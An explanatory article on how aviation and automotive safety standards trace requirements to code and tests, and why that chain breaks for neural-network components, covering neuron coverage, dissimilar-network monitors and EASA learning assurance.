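# Requirement traceability and compositional assurance for systems with learned components

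## How is a system shown to be safe from its requirements and its parts?

Requirement traceability means recording links, in both directions, between each system requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. Compositional assurance means using evidence about a system's parts to argue that the whole system is safe. Makers of aircraft and cars rely on both because they cannot test a finished product in every situation it will meet. They write down what the system must do, divide those requirements among the components, show that each component meets its share, and keep a record that an outside reviewer can follow.

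The method was developed around parts that people design and program by hand. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from instructions that an engineer wrote. As *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes, a neural network stores its information in numbers called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts on large amounts of data until the outputs are as good as it can make them. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole chain of processing stages, or one network that replaces it, only or mainly on the final output, so nobody needs to specify what the intermediate stages should compute.

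One example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle in its lane, such as a broken-down lorry. A camera films the road, and software estimates the distance to the lorry from each image. Other software uses that distance and the car's speed to decide whether to brake, and the brakes slow the car. A developer today would very likely use a learned component to estimate the distance, but to show how the classical method works, we first assume that engineers wrote all the software by hand.

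### Hazards and assurance levels

Showing that a system is safe starts with identifying what could go wrong, before anyone looks closely at the design. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance on this for makers of large airliners from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft in the United States. The maker begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what happens if each function of the airplane and its systems is lost or misbehaves, and classify each such failure condition by the severity of its effects. The severity determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously the maker must develop the parts involved. For software, DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, defines five levels of rigour, A to E.

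| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ | C |
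| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The FAA uses a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for something that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type. No single failure may cause a catastrophe either, however rare that failure is. Makers therefore reach 10⁻⁹ by designing systems so that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, if a hidden fault is present one time in a thousand, and the second failure that would make it catastrophic happens at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Multiplying the two is valid only if the failures are independent. If one power supply feeds both parts, losing it disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The FAA counts any set of failures that the maker cannot show to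 be independent as a single failure.

These figures suit hardware, which wears out or breaks at rates that engineers can measure. A software design mistake, however, is present in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever its triggering situation arises. Engineers traditionally caught such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for systems with complex or tightly connected functions, because nobody can determine all the states that the system and its neighbours might be in. Makers of these systems instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effects of a failure, the more of this work the maker must do.

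An assurance level measures effort and scrutiny. Level A software has no assigned failure rate, and DO-178C warns against inferring one from the level.

### Down the V and up again

Engineers usually draw the process as a V. Down the left side, they break requirements on the whole system into requirements on subsystems, then components, then pieces of code. Up the right side, they check the pieces, then the assembled components, then the system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

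In the V, validation checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification checks that the design meets them. The FAA expects both. A component can pass every test against a wrong requirement, and only validation has a chance of catching that error.

For the car, the top requirement is that it stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle in its lane. The engineers divide this four ways:

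- The camera delivers a usable image of the lane at a fixed rate.
- The distance software never overstates the distance by more than a stated margin.
- The decision software requests full braking as soon as the estimate, less that margin, has shrunk to the distance the car needs to stop.
- The brakes reach a stated deceleration within a stated time.

The limit on the distance software is deliberately asymmetric. If the software overstates the distance, the car brakes too late and hits the lorry. Understating it makes the car brake early, which is a separate hazard because the driver behind may not react in time, and has its own requirement.

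### The chain in DO-178C

DO-178C sets out the lower half of the V for aviation software. It dates from December 2011 and is called ED-12C in Europe. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as one way to comply, and an applicant may propose another if it gives an equivalent level of safety.

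The distance software is a good example of the chain, although a carmaker would document it under a different standard. The chain begins with the system requirement that the engineers allocated to software, which here is never to overstate the distance by more than the margin.

From that they write high-level requirements, which describe what the software does as seen from outside. One might read: given an image of an obstacle on the road, output the distance to it, within the margin, before the next image arrives. How the software does this is still open.

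Low-level requirements close that question. George Romanski, president of the certification company Verocel, explained them to Wong, in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, as requirements with enough detail that a programmer can write the software directly from them. For a single camera on a flat road, one low-level requirement can be a line of school geometry:

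d = f · h / (y − y₀)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is the camera's height above the road, y is the image row where the obstacle touches the road, and y₀ is the row of the horizon. Rows are numbered from the top of the image down, so a nearer obstacle, which touches the road lower in the image, has a larger y − y₀ and a smaller d.

The formula is then written as source code, perhaps three lines long, and a compiler turns that code into the executable program that runs in the vehicle. A reviewer can point to the line that does the division and name the requirement it implements.

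Tests come from the requirements too. Some give the finished program images with a known distance and check the margin. Others give the formula chosen values of y and compare the result with a hand calculation. Testers also have to try abnormal inputs. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its engineers on what the 2011 revision changed, these robustness tests are also based on requirements, so if no requirement covers the abnormal case, the developer has to amend the requirements.

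The abnormal case here is y = y₀, where the formula divides by zero. A sensible programmer adds a guard that reports the maximum range if the obstacle touches the road at or above the horizon row. No higher requirement specifies this behaviour, so it needs a derived requirement, the standard's term for one that goes beyond the requirements at the level above. The FAA notes that the developer must state the reason for each derived requirement and pass it to the people doing the system safety assessment. The guard can be dangerous where the road rises ahead, because a lorry quite close to the car can touch the road at the horizon row. The guard then reports the maximum range, and the car does not brake. A programmer trying to avoid a division by zero may miss this, but a safety engineer who reads the derived requirement has a fair chance of noticing it.

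### What the links are for

DO-178C requires developers to keep trace data, the recorded links from system requirements through high-level and low-level requirements to source code, and from requirements to test cases, test procedures and test results. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, stresses that developers must also trace upward, from every piece of source code to a low-level requirement and so on up to the system requirements. Similarly, for space software, NASA's *SWE-052*, a handbook entry on traceability, recommends a matrix with one row per requirement and the linked items in columns.

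Reading the matrix downwards reveals missing functions. If the high-level requirement about the margin is missing a low-level requirement, code or a test, the empty cell shows that something was left out.

Tracing code up to its requirements exposes unintended functions. NASA calls code without a parent requirement an orphan. If the team decides it needs the orphan, it writes the missing requirement. If not, the code is a liability because it adds ways for the system to fail.

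The links also show what a change affects. If the manufacturer fits a new camera with a different lens, the focal length f changes. Because f appears in one low-level requirement, the team can follow the trace from there down to the lines of code and tests it must revisit, and up to the margin that the distance software guarantees and the decision software relies on. NASA also links software requirements to the hazards they help control and to the defects found against them, so an engineer reading a defect report can see which hazard it relates to.

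A complete trace doesn't make the requirements right. If nobody thought of hills, the trace for the flat-road formula can fill every cell in the matrix and the car will still be unsafe on hills. But the trace does make the formula and its assumption visible to someone who might object.

The level determines how much of the chain a developer must show. For Level D, the 2011 revision dropped the objectives of developing low-level requirements and source code, according to the FAA. This change matters a good deal for learned components.

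### Code that no requirement asked for

People enter traces by hand and sometimes make mistakes, so structural coverage analysis serves as an independent check. The developer writes tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, then runs them and records which parts of the code they exercised. The usual technique, as described by LDRA, another tool supplier, is to add recording calls to a copy of the source code and run the tests on that copy.

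If the requirements describe everything the software does, and the tests cover the requirements, then the tests should reach all the code. Any code they don't reach needs an explanation. A test may be missing, or the code may do something useful that no requirement describes. The code may also be there by mistake, and DO-178C calls code that traces to no requirement extraneous code. Or the developer may have deliberately switched the code off for this version of the product, in which case it counts as deactivated and has its own rules.

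The meaning of "reach" depends on the assurance level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, which may combine several simpler ones called conditions. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

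Suppose the braking software contains one decision: brake if the obstacle is in the lane and the estimated distance is within the stopping distance, or if the camera has stopped sending images. The three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Obstacle in lane | Within stopping distance | Images have stopped | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
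| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lane condition and have opposite outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for distance, and of tests 3 and 4 for the missing images. Tests 1 and 2 alone satisfy the weaker Level B criterion for this line, because the decision comes out both ways. But a program that ignored distance and braked for any obstacle in the lane would pass both of those tests and fail test 3.

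MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests. It is still expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers considered the requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to the lack of literature on MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), which they wrote with co-authors from Boeing and the FAA, partly filled that gap. The 2011 revision also loosened the rule slightly. The FAA now accepts "masking" MC/DC, where other conditions may change between a pair of tests as long as they cannot influence the result.

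Two further checks cover more than individual decisions. At Level A, the developer must verify any machine instructions the compiler generates that correspond to nothing in the source code. The tests must also exercise the connections through which one software component passes data to another or triggers it to run. Both checks were difficult because tools were lacking, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015).

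Coverage can reveal code that has no requirement, but it misses requirements that nobody wrote down or implemented, which is a large gap. A handful of tests fully covers the flat-road formula whether or not the road has hills. Coverage also assumes that a program's branches determine its behaviour, which is roughly true of hand-written code but not of neural networks.

### The same chain in cars

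Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018. Its logic is close to aviation's, but its vocabulary differs. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (Nolte and Maurer, 2025) traces the process, which starts with the item definition, a document that records what the system does, where its boundary lies and how it interacts with the rest of the vehicle. In the hazard analysis that follows, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how well the people involved could still control it. Together, the ratings determine whether the event is assigned an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), or needs only ordinary quality management.

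Each hazard gets a safety goal, which inherits the hazard's ASIL. In the example, the goal is that the car does not fail to brake for a stationary obstacle in its lane. Suppose the analysis rates it ASIL D. Functional safety requirements say what must happen to meet the goal, such as detecting the obstacle in time and starting to brake, without specifying a technology. Technical safety requirements assign these functions to specific parts, such as a particular camera and processor, and set deadlines and the response to a lost image. Software safety requirements are derived from those and include the margin on the distance estimate. Nolte and Maurer point to the clauses that require developers to trace hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding architectural designs. They also find that the general systems-engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, is stricter because it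 requires every process to produce traceability documentation.

The part of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles*) on safety analyses limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. The standard therefore covers a camera whose cable breaks, but it is much less useful for a camera system that works as built and still misjudges the distance to a lorry.

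Developing to ASIL D is expensive, and ISO 26262 lets developers divide the work between parts through ASIL decomposition. The developer replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assigns them to separate parts. Each part may then be developed to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at ordinary quality management. For example, the engineers might add a radar that measures the distance to the lorry independently, and develop both the camera and radar paths to ASIL B.

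The permission applies only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. If they aren't, both requirements go back to the original level, as Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The developer has to show independence through a dependent failure analysis, a search for anything that could defeat both parts together. In the example, the camera path and the radar path might run on the same chip. They might also call the same routine to decide whether the obstacle is in the car's lane, in which case one bug could make both ignore the lorry.

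### From parts back to the whole

A carmaker collects all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be that the car stops for stationary obstacles on the roads and in the weather it was built for. Narrower claims about the camera, the distance software, the decision software and the brakes support it, and test reports, reviews and analyses support those claims. In civil aviation, the applicant mostly argues for safety by showing compliance with regulations through methods agreed with the authority, but the trace serves the same purpose.

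The safety argument must show that the component requirements together are enough to meet the system requirement, which testing each component against its own requirements cannot establish. Nolte and Maurer treat safety as an emergent property of the whole system and warn that sub-systems that have each passed their safety approval can add up to an unsafe vehicle. The FAA similarly warns that airplane failure conditions that engineers individually classify as minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

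For the car with hand-written software, engineers can make the case with a short calculation. The estimate exceeds the true distance by at most the margin, and the decision software subtracts that margin before it compares the result with the stopping distance. The car therefore starts braking while it still has room to stop, provided the brakes deliver the deceleration that the stopping distance assumes and the road is flat enough for the formula. These two conditions are assumptions about another part of the system or about the world, and somebody has to check them. Engineers can write such dependencies formally as contracts, which pair an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component itself.

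## Why does the requirement trace stop at a learned component?

Suppose the carmaker replaces the hand-written distance software with a neural network. The system requirement stays the same, and so does the high-level requirement, because it doesn't specify a method. The problem starts at the level below the high-level requirement.

The flat-road formula made that step look easier than it is because it takes y, the image row where the obstacle touches the road, as given. The system has to find that row among the pixels. People do this easily, but a programmer would have to write rules that find the bottom edge of any lorry, in any light and from any angle, and of fallen trees, skips and anything else that might be in the lane.

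### Where the links break

DO-178C expects low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that engineers can't write such requirements for most tasks given to neural networks. If engineers could break "detect pedestrians" into steps that precise, they would program the steps themselves. They train a network instead because decades of hand-programmed computer vision gave worse results. The difficulty therefore comes from the function, and any other implementation would have the same problem.

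The V model in ISO 26262 assumes that a component's safety requirements are completely specified, so that engineers can verify each refinement against the one above. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that such categories also need examples. For instance, a rule that pedestrians walk upright on two legs leaves out a child on a scooter and a man kneeling to change a tyre.

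The link from code to requirements fails for another reason. A network's source code is short and generic. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results, applies a simple function, and repeats for the next layer. The same code could read X-rays if someone loaded different weights. Everything specific to lorries is in the weights, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the weights' values to particular functions. DO-178C has a category for data that changes what a program does, the parameter data item, meant for things like configuration tables. But the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which Dmitriev and colleagues judge impossible for a large network.

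Derived requirements disappear as well. The programmer had to record the guard for the horizon row, so a safety engineer could object to it. The network also responds in some way when a lorry appears at the horizon row, but nobody chose that response, so nobody writes it down for a safety engineer to object to.

Structural coverage was supposed to provide an independent check on the requirement trace. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The code also has very few branches, so MC/DC has few decisions to measure. Full coverage therefore shows only that the network ran. More generally, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a review of automotive software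 safety methods in which about 40% did not apply to learned models.

The network learns its task from training data, in this case road images labelled with the true distance. These data serve as an implicit specification, but a poor one. The formula gives an answer for every possible row y, whereas a labelled image gives the answer only for that image. Two networks can therefore fit the same images equally well and give different answers for a new one, a problem called underspecification. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the resulting mismatch between what developers intend and what the network does as inevitable, but notes that these networks are so useful because they need no explicit specification.

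### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between the intended and specified functions the semantic gap. They trace it to three causes: the environment is too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make. For example, a human driver needs no written definition of an obstacle, but somebody has to supply one when the car makes the decision.

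A network can learn a function that nobody is able to specify, but its developers must still show that what it learned matches an intention they never wrote down. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a network might put the probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian at 83%. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

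Engineers can still write some requirements for a network. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) translates a requirement to identify pedestrians into one about the boxes the network draws around them. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. A tester can measure that, but the requirement doesn't define "pedestrian", so the test depends on a person having looked at each image and decided where the pedestrian is.

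It is also unclear whether a figure like 10% is the right one. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that safety cases for automated driving express safety requirements at the level of the vehicle, while proposals for learned components argue about the component's performance. They find that the argument connecting the two is missing and offer a template for it. Without such an argument, a team can show that its network meets a requirement but not why meeting it keeps people safe.

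Developers can narrow the gap by requiring less of the system. Burton and colleagues list the usual measures: restricting the car to mapped areas or particular stretches of motorway, confining the learned parts to well-defined jobs, and checking their output against other sensors. Each measure either limits what the car can do or adds the cost of extra components.

### When there is something to check the network against

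The gap is much smaller when a network imitates a function engineers have already specified. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace advisory tool that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact neural network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm. Because the algorithm still exists, engineers can run both on any input and compare the answers.

The car could also have a network like this, such as a small one in the decision software that approximates stopping distance from speed and road grip. The physics equation for stopping distance would give the right answer for every combination of speed and grip, including ones that no test car ever drove. The weights would still be unreadable, but the equation would be a low-level requirement to which the team could trace the network as a whole. They could also test as densely as they liked, or try to prove a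 bound on the error over the whole range of inputs.

A laser scanner can measure the distance to a lorry in a recorded scene, which gives a reference for checking the distance network. There is no such reference for an image nobody has recorded, because no equation takes the pixels and returns the distance. It is even harder to establish whether an object counts as an obstacle, because a cardboard box and a concrete block can look alike and no instrument on the test car measures which of them it should brake for. Evidence about the network therefore comes from collected scenes, and the argument that it will also work in other scenes needs other support.

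### Tracing the decisions instead

Aravantinos and Diehl wanted something engineers could use without waiting for research to make networks understandable. For each document that DO-178C expects, they looked for the item in a deep-learning project that plays the same role.

The training dataset, the network architecture and the learning configuration replace low-level requirements and software architecture. The learning configuration is everything else that influences training, such as the loss function (which scores how wrong each answer is), the learning rate, the random seeds and the software versions. The dataset, architecture and configuration are enough for a deep-learning framework to generate the network, just as low-level requirements are enough for a programmer to write the code. The source code consists of the part people write and the weights that training produces. There are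 no low-level tests, because nothing remains for them to test. The test dataset replaces the high-level tests, but nobody expects a network to pass every test in it.

They then propose traces between these items and add a document called the domain coverage model to connect the high-level requirement to the data. A requirement like "recognise obstacles in an urban context" applies to every picture in an urban dataset, so tracing each picture to it explains nothing. The domain coverage model divides "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, and each picture traces to the part it belongs to. If a part has hardly any pictures, either the data has a gap or the division is too fine. Writing the model can also expose ambiguities, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

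If a model of the car's data had a part for "lorry just over the crest of a hill", an engineer would see at once if the dataset had no such images. But if nobody thought of hills, the model would look complete without that part, as a conventional trace would. The model also describes only the data. An anonymous reviewer for SAFECOMP 2019, the safety conference that rejected the paper, objected that tracing the data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews with the paper, and this objection seems to me hard to answer.

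One proposal is to trace the engineers' decisions about the architecture and the learning configuration. Engineers develop a network by testing a version, changing something and testing again. Each version would link to the previous one and to its own score on a single agreed metric, so that a reviewer could check that every change was an improvement. The metric can reflect safety, for instance by tolerating a car mistaken for a pedestrian but penalising a pedestrian mistaken for a car.

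This trace explains why the final network has the layers it has, but it gives little information about how well the network handles lorries. If a change improves the distance estimates for moving cars and slightly worsens those for parked lorries, the overall score can rise and the trace will record progress. Aravantinos and Diehl also admit that a developer could deliver only the last version and claim to have got it right first time. They consider requiring every project to start from a catalogue of simple networks and grow in small steps, but some networks only start to work once they have enough layers. Their scheme also assumes a fixed dataset, which they concede is unrealistic for driving, and it doesn't cover layers that a team took from a network trained for another task.

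### Coverage for neurons

Other researchers tried to repair the coverage check itself by counting what happens inside the network instead of lines of code. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, which is the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. DeepGauge introduced finer measures in 2018. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Another counts neurons that the tests push outside that range. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists well over a dozen criteria, some of which follow paths through several layers.

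One of the newer criteria, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, partly because its value has no upper bound. When statement coverage is below 100%, the developer must explain the statements that were missed. A tester can't get a list of what was missed from NLC, because its value can always go higher.

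The evidence that these criteria find faults is weak. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven of them on five transformer language models and four tasks. Inputs that made a model fail added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. The criteria were better at measuring how varied a test set was. They tracked the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more failures, a gain of 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction.

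These were language models, and a camera network might behave differently. However, Ren and colleagues also cite earlier critical studies, mostly of image networks, that found some criteria correlated poorly with model quality. Even if the correlation were better, a developer whose test suite misses neuron 4,071 would have no requirement to look for, as they would for a missed line of code. A varied test set is useful, but counting neurons doesn't expose functions that nobody asked for.

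### The runway sign classifier at DAL D

Dmitriev and colleagues worked through the DO-178C objectives one by one for a neural network. The system is hypothetical, but they built and trained the network. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the signs beside runways and taxiways, and the network finds each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction or as information. In the least critical version, the system reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it, so a failure has minor effects and Level D is enough.

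Their earlier certification analysis supplied the main argument. A trained network is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations, so a programmer can write source code directly from it. That makes the network a low-level requirement, much as a design model is in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so developers don't have to show that the weights trace to any requirement, even though the weights still don't.

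Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, then worked through the 11 development and verification objectives that do apply. They wrote text requirements for the network to accept a 128-by-128-pixel image, handle signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, answer within 100 milliseconds and detect more than 95% of the signs. They treated the training data as part of the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed the images for accuracy and consistency as they would review text. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group tested, so a reviewer could confirm that every requirement had a test.

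The images came mainly from a flight simulator, FlightGear. About 1,000 were generated and 500 kept, with 55% used for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. About 50 real frames from videos of taxiing aircraft were added. The robustness tests included poor light and objects that had writing on them but weren't signs. The network scored above 99% on the combined real and simulated test images, and the paper concludes that a developer can meet every Level D objective.

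The 99% score deserves some caution. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the validation images, so the researchers examined the failures, corrected the data, retrained and tested again until it passed. That is sensible engineering, but Aravantinos and Diehl reserve the test set for when no more changes are planned, because it stops being an independent measure if a team keeps adjusting the network to it. The 99% is also the share of actual signs that the network found, so false detections don't lower it. The researchers say that they picked the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily and used the small real dataset to demonstrate the method. The study does show that the paperwork can be completed at Level D, largely because Level D doesn't cover the parts of the trace that a network breaks.

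### What changed for DAL C

Level C does require this. The more critical version of the classifier warns the crew when the aircraft is about to pass a sign it shouldn't, and can brake automatically. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues kept the first network and added a second that differed from it in as many ways as they could manage. The first was a YOLOv2 detector in MATLAB, trained on FlightGear images. The second was a Faster R-CNN detector in Python, with a different internal design, trained by a different person on images from another simulator, X-Plane. A monitor compares their outputs and marks the output as invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or their boxes overlap too little.

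The team develops each network to Level D, while the system as a whole counts as Level C. This reasoning resembles ASIL decomposition in cars.

They also traced the data more finely, writing explicit requirements for the dataset that covered three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. Software they wrote tagged each image with the requirements it met and produced a matrix and a coverage chart. This is close to the domain coverage model that Aravantinos and Diehl had proposed, and it has the same uses and limits. The dataset requirements cover distances from 10 to 16 metres, although the system requirement carried over from the earlier study is to recognise signs less than 75 metres away. Anyone who follows the trace can see that mismatch, but the chart can hide missing combinations of conditions. The six categories allow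 1,296 combinations, so a set of 500 images could fill every row of the chart and still leave at least 796 combinations with no image, perhaps including snow at dusk at the longest distance.

The authors analysed 23 additional objectives for Level C. They count 14 as met directly, four as covered by testing the network instead of the final executable code, and five as justified by the architecture. Their detailed table states the architectural justification explicitly for four.

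| What DO-178C asks for at Level C | What the study offers |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements exist | The trained networks |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | Test results for the networks |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | Two dissimilar networks and the monitor |
| Derived low-level requirements go to the safety assessment | Two dissimilar networks and the monitor |
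| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Two dissimilar networks and the monitor |
| Tests execute every statement | Two dissimilar networks and the monitor |

The bottom four rows are the objectives that would expose unintended behaviour in hand-written software. For the classifier, the monitor has to expose it during operation, and it can only do so when the two networks make different errors. The researchers took a lot of care over this, but both networks learned from simulated scenes, and the study reports how closely their boxes agree but not how often both are wrong together. The overlap threshold is 0.32, meaning that the shared area of the two boxes must be at least about a third of the total area they cover. The researchers chose this value to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, and they don't derive it from a safety requirement.

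A monitor that suppresses output can also block a correct warning. If one network detects the "do not enter" sign and the other misses it, the monitor invalidates the correct detection. The invalid flag could alert the crew to the disagreement, but they would have to act without knowing what the sign said.

Regulators may not accept the reduction to Level D either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not give a learned component credit or a lower assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. The rule may still allow the reduction here, because the design also has two dissimilar networks and a monitor, but an applicant couldn't count on it.

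### What a trace to data can replace

The classifier studies do show that tracing to data helps find causes. When the first network underperformed, its developers worked back from the failed images and found two problems they could fix. Some conditions had too few training examples, and the image generator had put some boxes in slightly the wrong place. After an incident, a record of each network's exact dataset and training settings also lets an investigator establish what the installed network learned from.

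A trace to training data also gives configuration control, though a weaker kind than a trace to a formula does. If the carmaker fits a new lens, the trace leads to all the images taken through the old one instead of to one formula and its tests. The engineers replace or supplement those images and retrain, which can change every weight. They can use the trace to find which data to change but not which behaviour stayed the same, so they have to repeat all the tests, including those for situations unrelated to the lens.

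The trace to data does very little to expose unintended behaviour. Suppose that most of the broken-down lorries in the training images had a warning triangle behind them, and the network learned to rely on the triangle. Every image traces to the requirement about stationary obstacles, the weights trace to the dataset, and the network performs well on test images collected in the same way. In hand-written software, a routine that looked for triangles would be an orphan, and a reviewer could ask why it was there. The network has no such routine, so the dependence stays hidden until somebody tests a lorry without a triangle.

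## What do standards and regulators accept instead?

Aviation regulators accept that nobody can trace a requirement into a network's weights. The FAA concedes in a research plan that low-level traceability is not "appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies". In a set of slides, Cofer (2023), of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, called the traceability objectives irrelevant to machine learning.

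EASA's alternative is learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency argued for shifting assurance towards the data and the learning process, and that it expected the hardest part to be guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample also performs well on data it has never seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's current definition, which applies the older idea of development assurance to errors in the learning process. The definition adds that the component must satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance", which means it is expected to be wrong sometimes.

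### The machine-learning constituent

Learning assurance applies to a unit called the machine-learning constituent. EASA introduced the term, and a joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States adopted it. The committee is drafting a standard for learned components in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), define the constituent as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance.

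For the distance estimate, the constituent consists of the network, the code that crops and resizes each camera image for the network, and the code that converts the network's output to metres. It makes sense to assess them together because the estimates can be wrong even when each piece works as its programmer intended. This can happen if the car shrinks images by a different method from the one used for the training images.

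The constituent sits between the system and the individual items of software and hardware. The established standards still apply above and below it, so engineers assess hazards as before and write the onboard software under DO-178C.

### One requirement through the W

In the classical V, programmers write code at the bottom. For a learned component, the V becomes a W. Developers go down from the constituent's requirements to data and training, then up to a trained model that they have checked. They go down again to the code that runs the model on the vehicle's computer, then up through integration to system tests. The car's distance requirement illustrates these steps, although a carmaker would use different standards.

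The requirement changes when engineers apply it to the constituent. They required that the hand-written software never overstate the distance by more than the margin. They cannot expect this of a network, so they specify that, under stated conditions, the estimate may exceed the true distance by more than the margin in at most a given fraction of images. This weakens the argument for the whole car, because the decision software subtracts the margin on the assumption that the error never exceeds it. Someone now has to show that the images with larger errors don't lead to a crash.

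Next, the engineers define the stated conditions. The car's operational design domain might be country roads in daylight, but the engineers must describe the constituent's conditions by properties that affect a camera, such as the sun's height, the steepness of a crest and the kinds of obstacle. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on this translation and on keeping it traceable down to the networks.

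The conditions lead to requirements on the data. EASA's objectives DM-07 and DM-08 cover data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and developers have to verify the datasets against their specifications. One data requirement might be that the images include stationary lorries just over a crest, at every distance at which the car might need to start braking. Another might set the accuracy of the laser scanner that supplies the true distances, since a label that is wrong by more than the margin can't be used to check it. A reviewer can still trace each of these to the requirement on the constituent in the ordinary way.

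Traceability breaks at training because no record connects the margin to particular weights. The developers record every step from raw data to finished model, but this shows only how a given version was produced. They connect the margin to the weights afterwards by measurement, choosing performance metrics and checking the trained model on independent data under objectives LM-02 and LM-05. LM-04 adds a quantified bound on generalisation. A typical bound states that, with 99% confidence, the network's error rate over all images from these conditions is at most its error rate on the test images plus some small amount ε, which shrinks as more images are tested. The bound holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the car will meet. If the collection left out some roads, testing on more images from it doesn't help.

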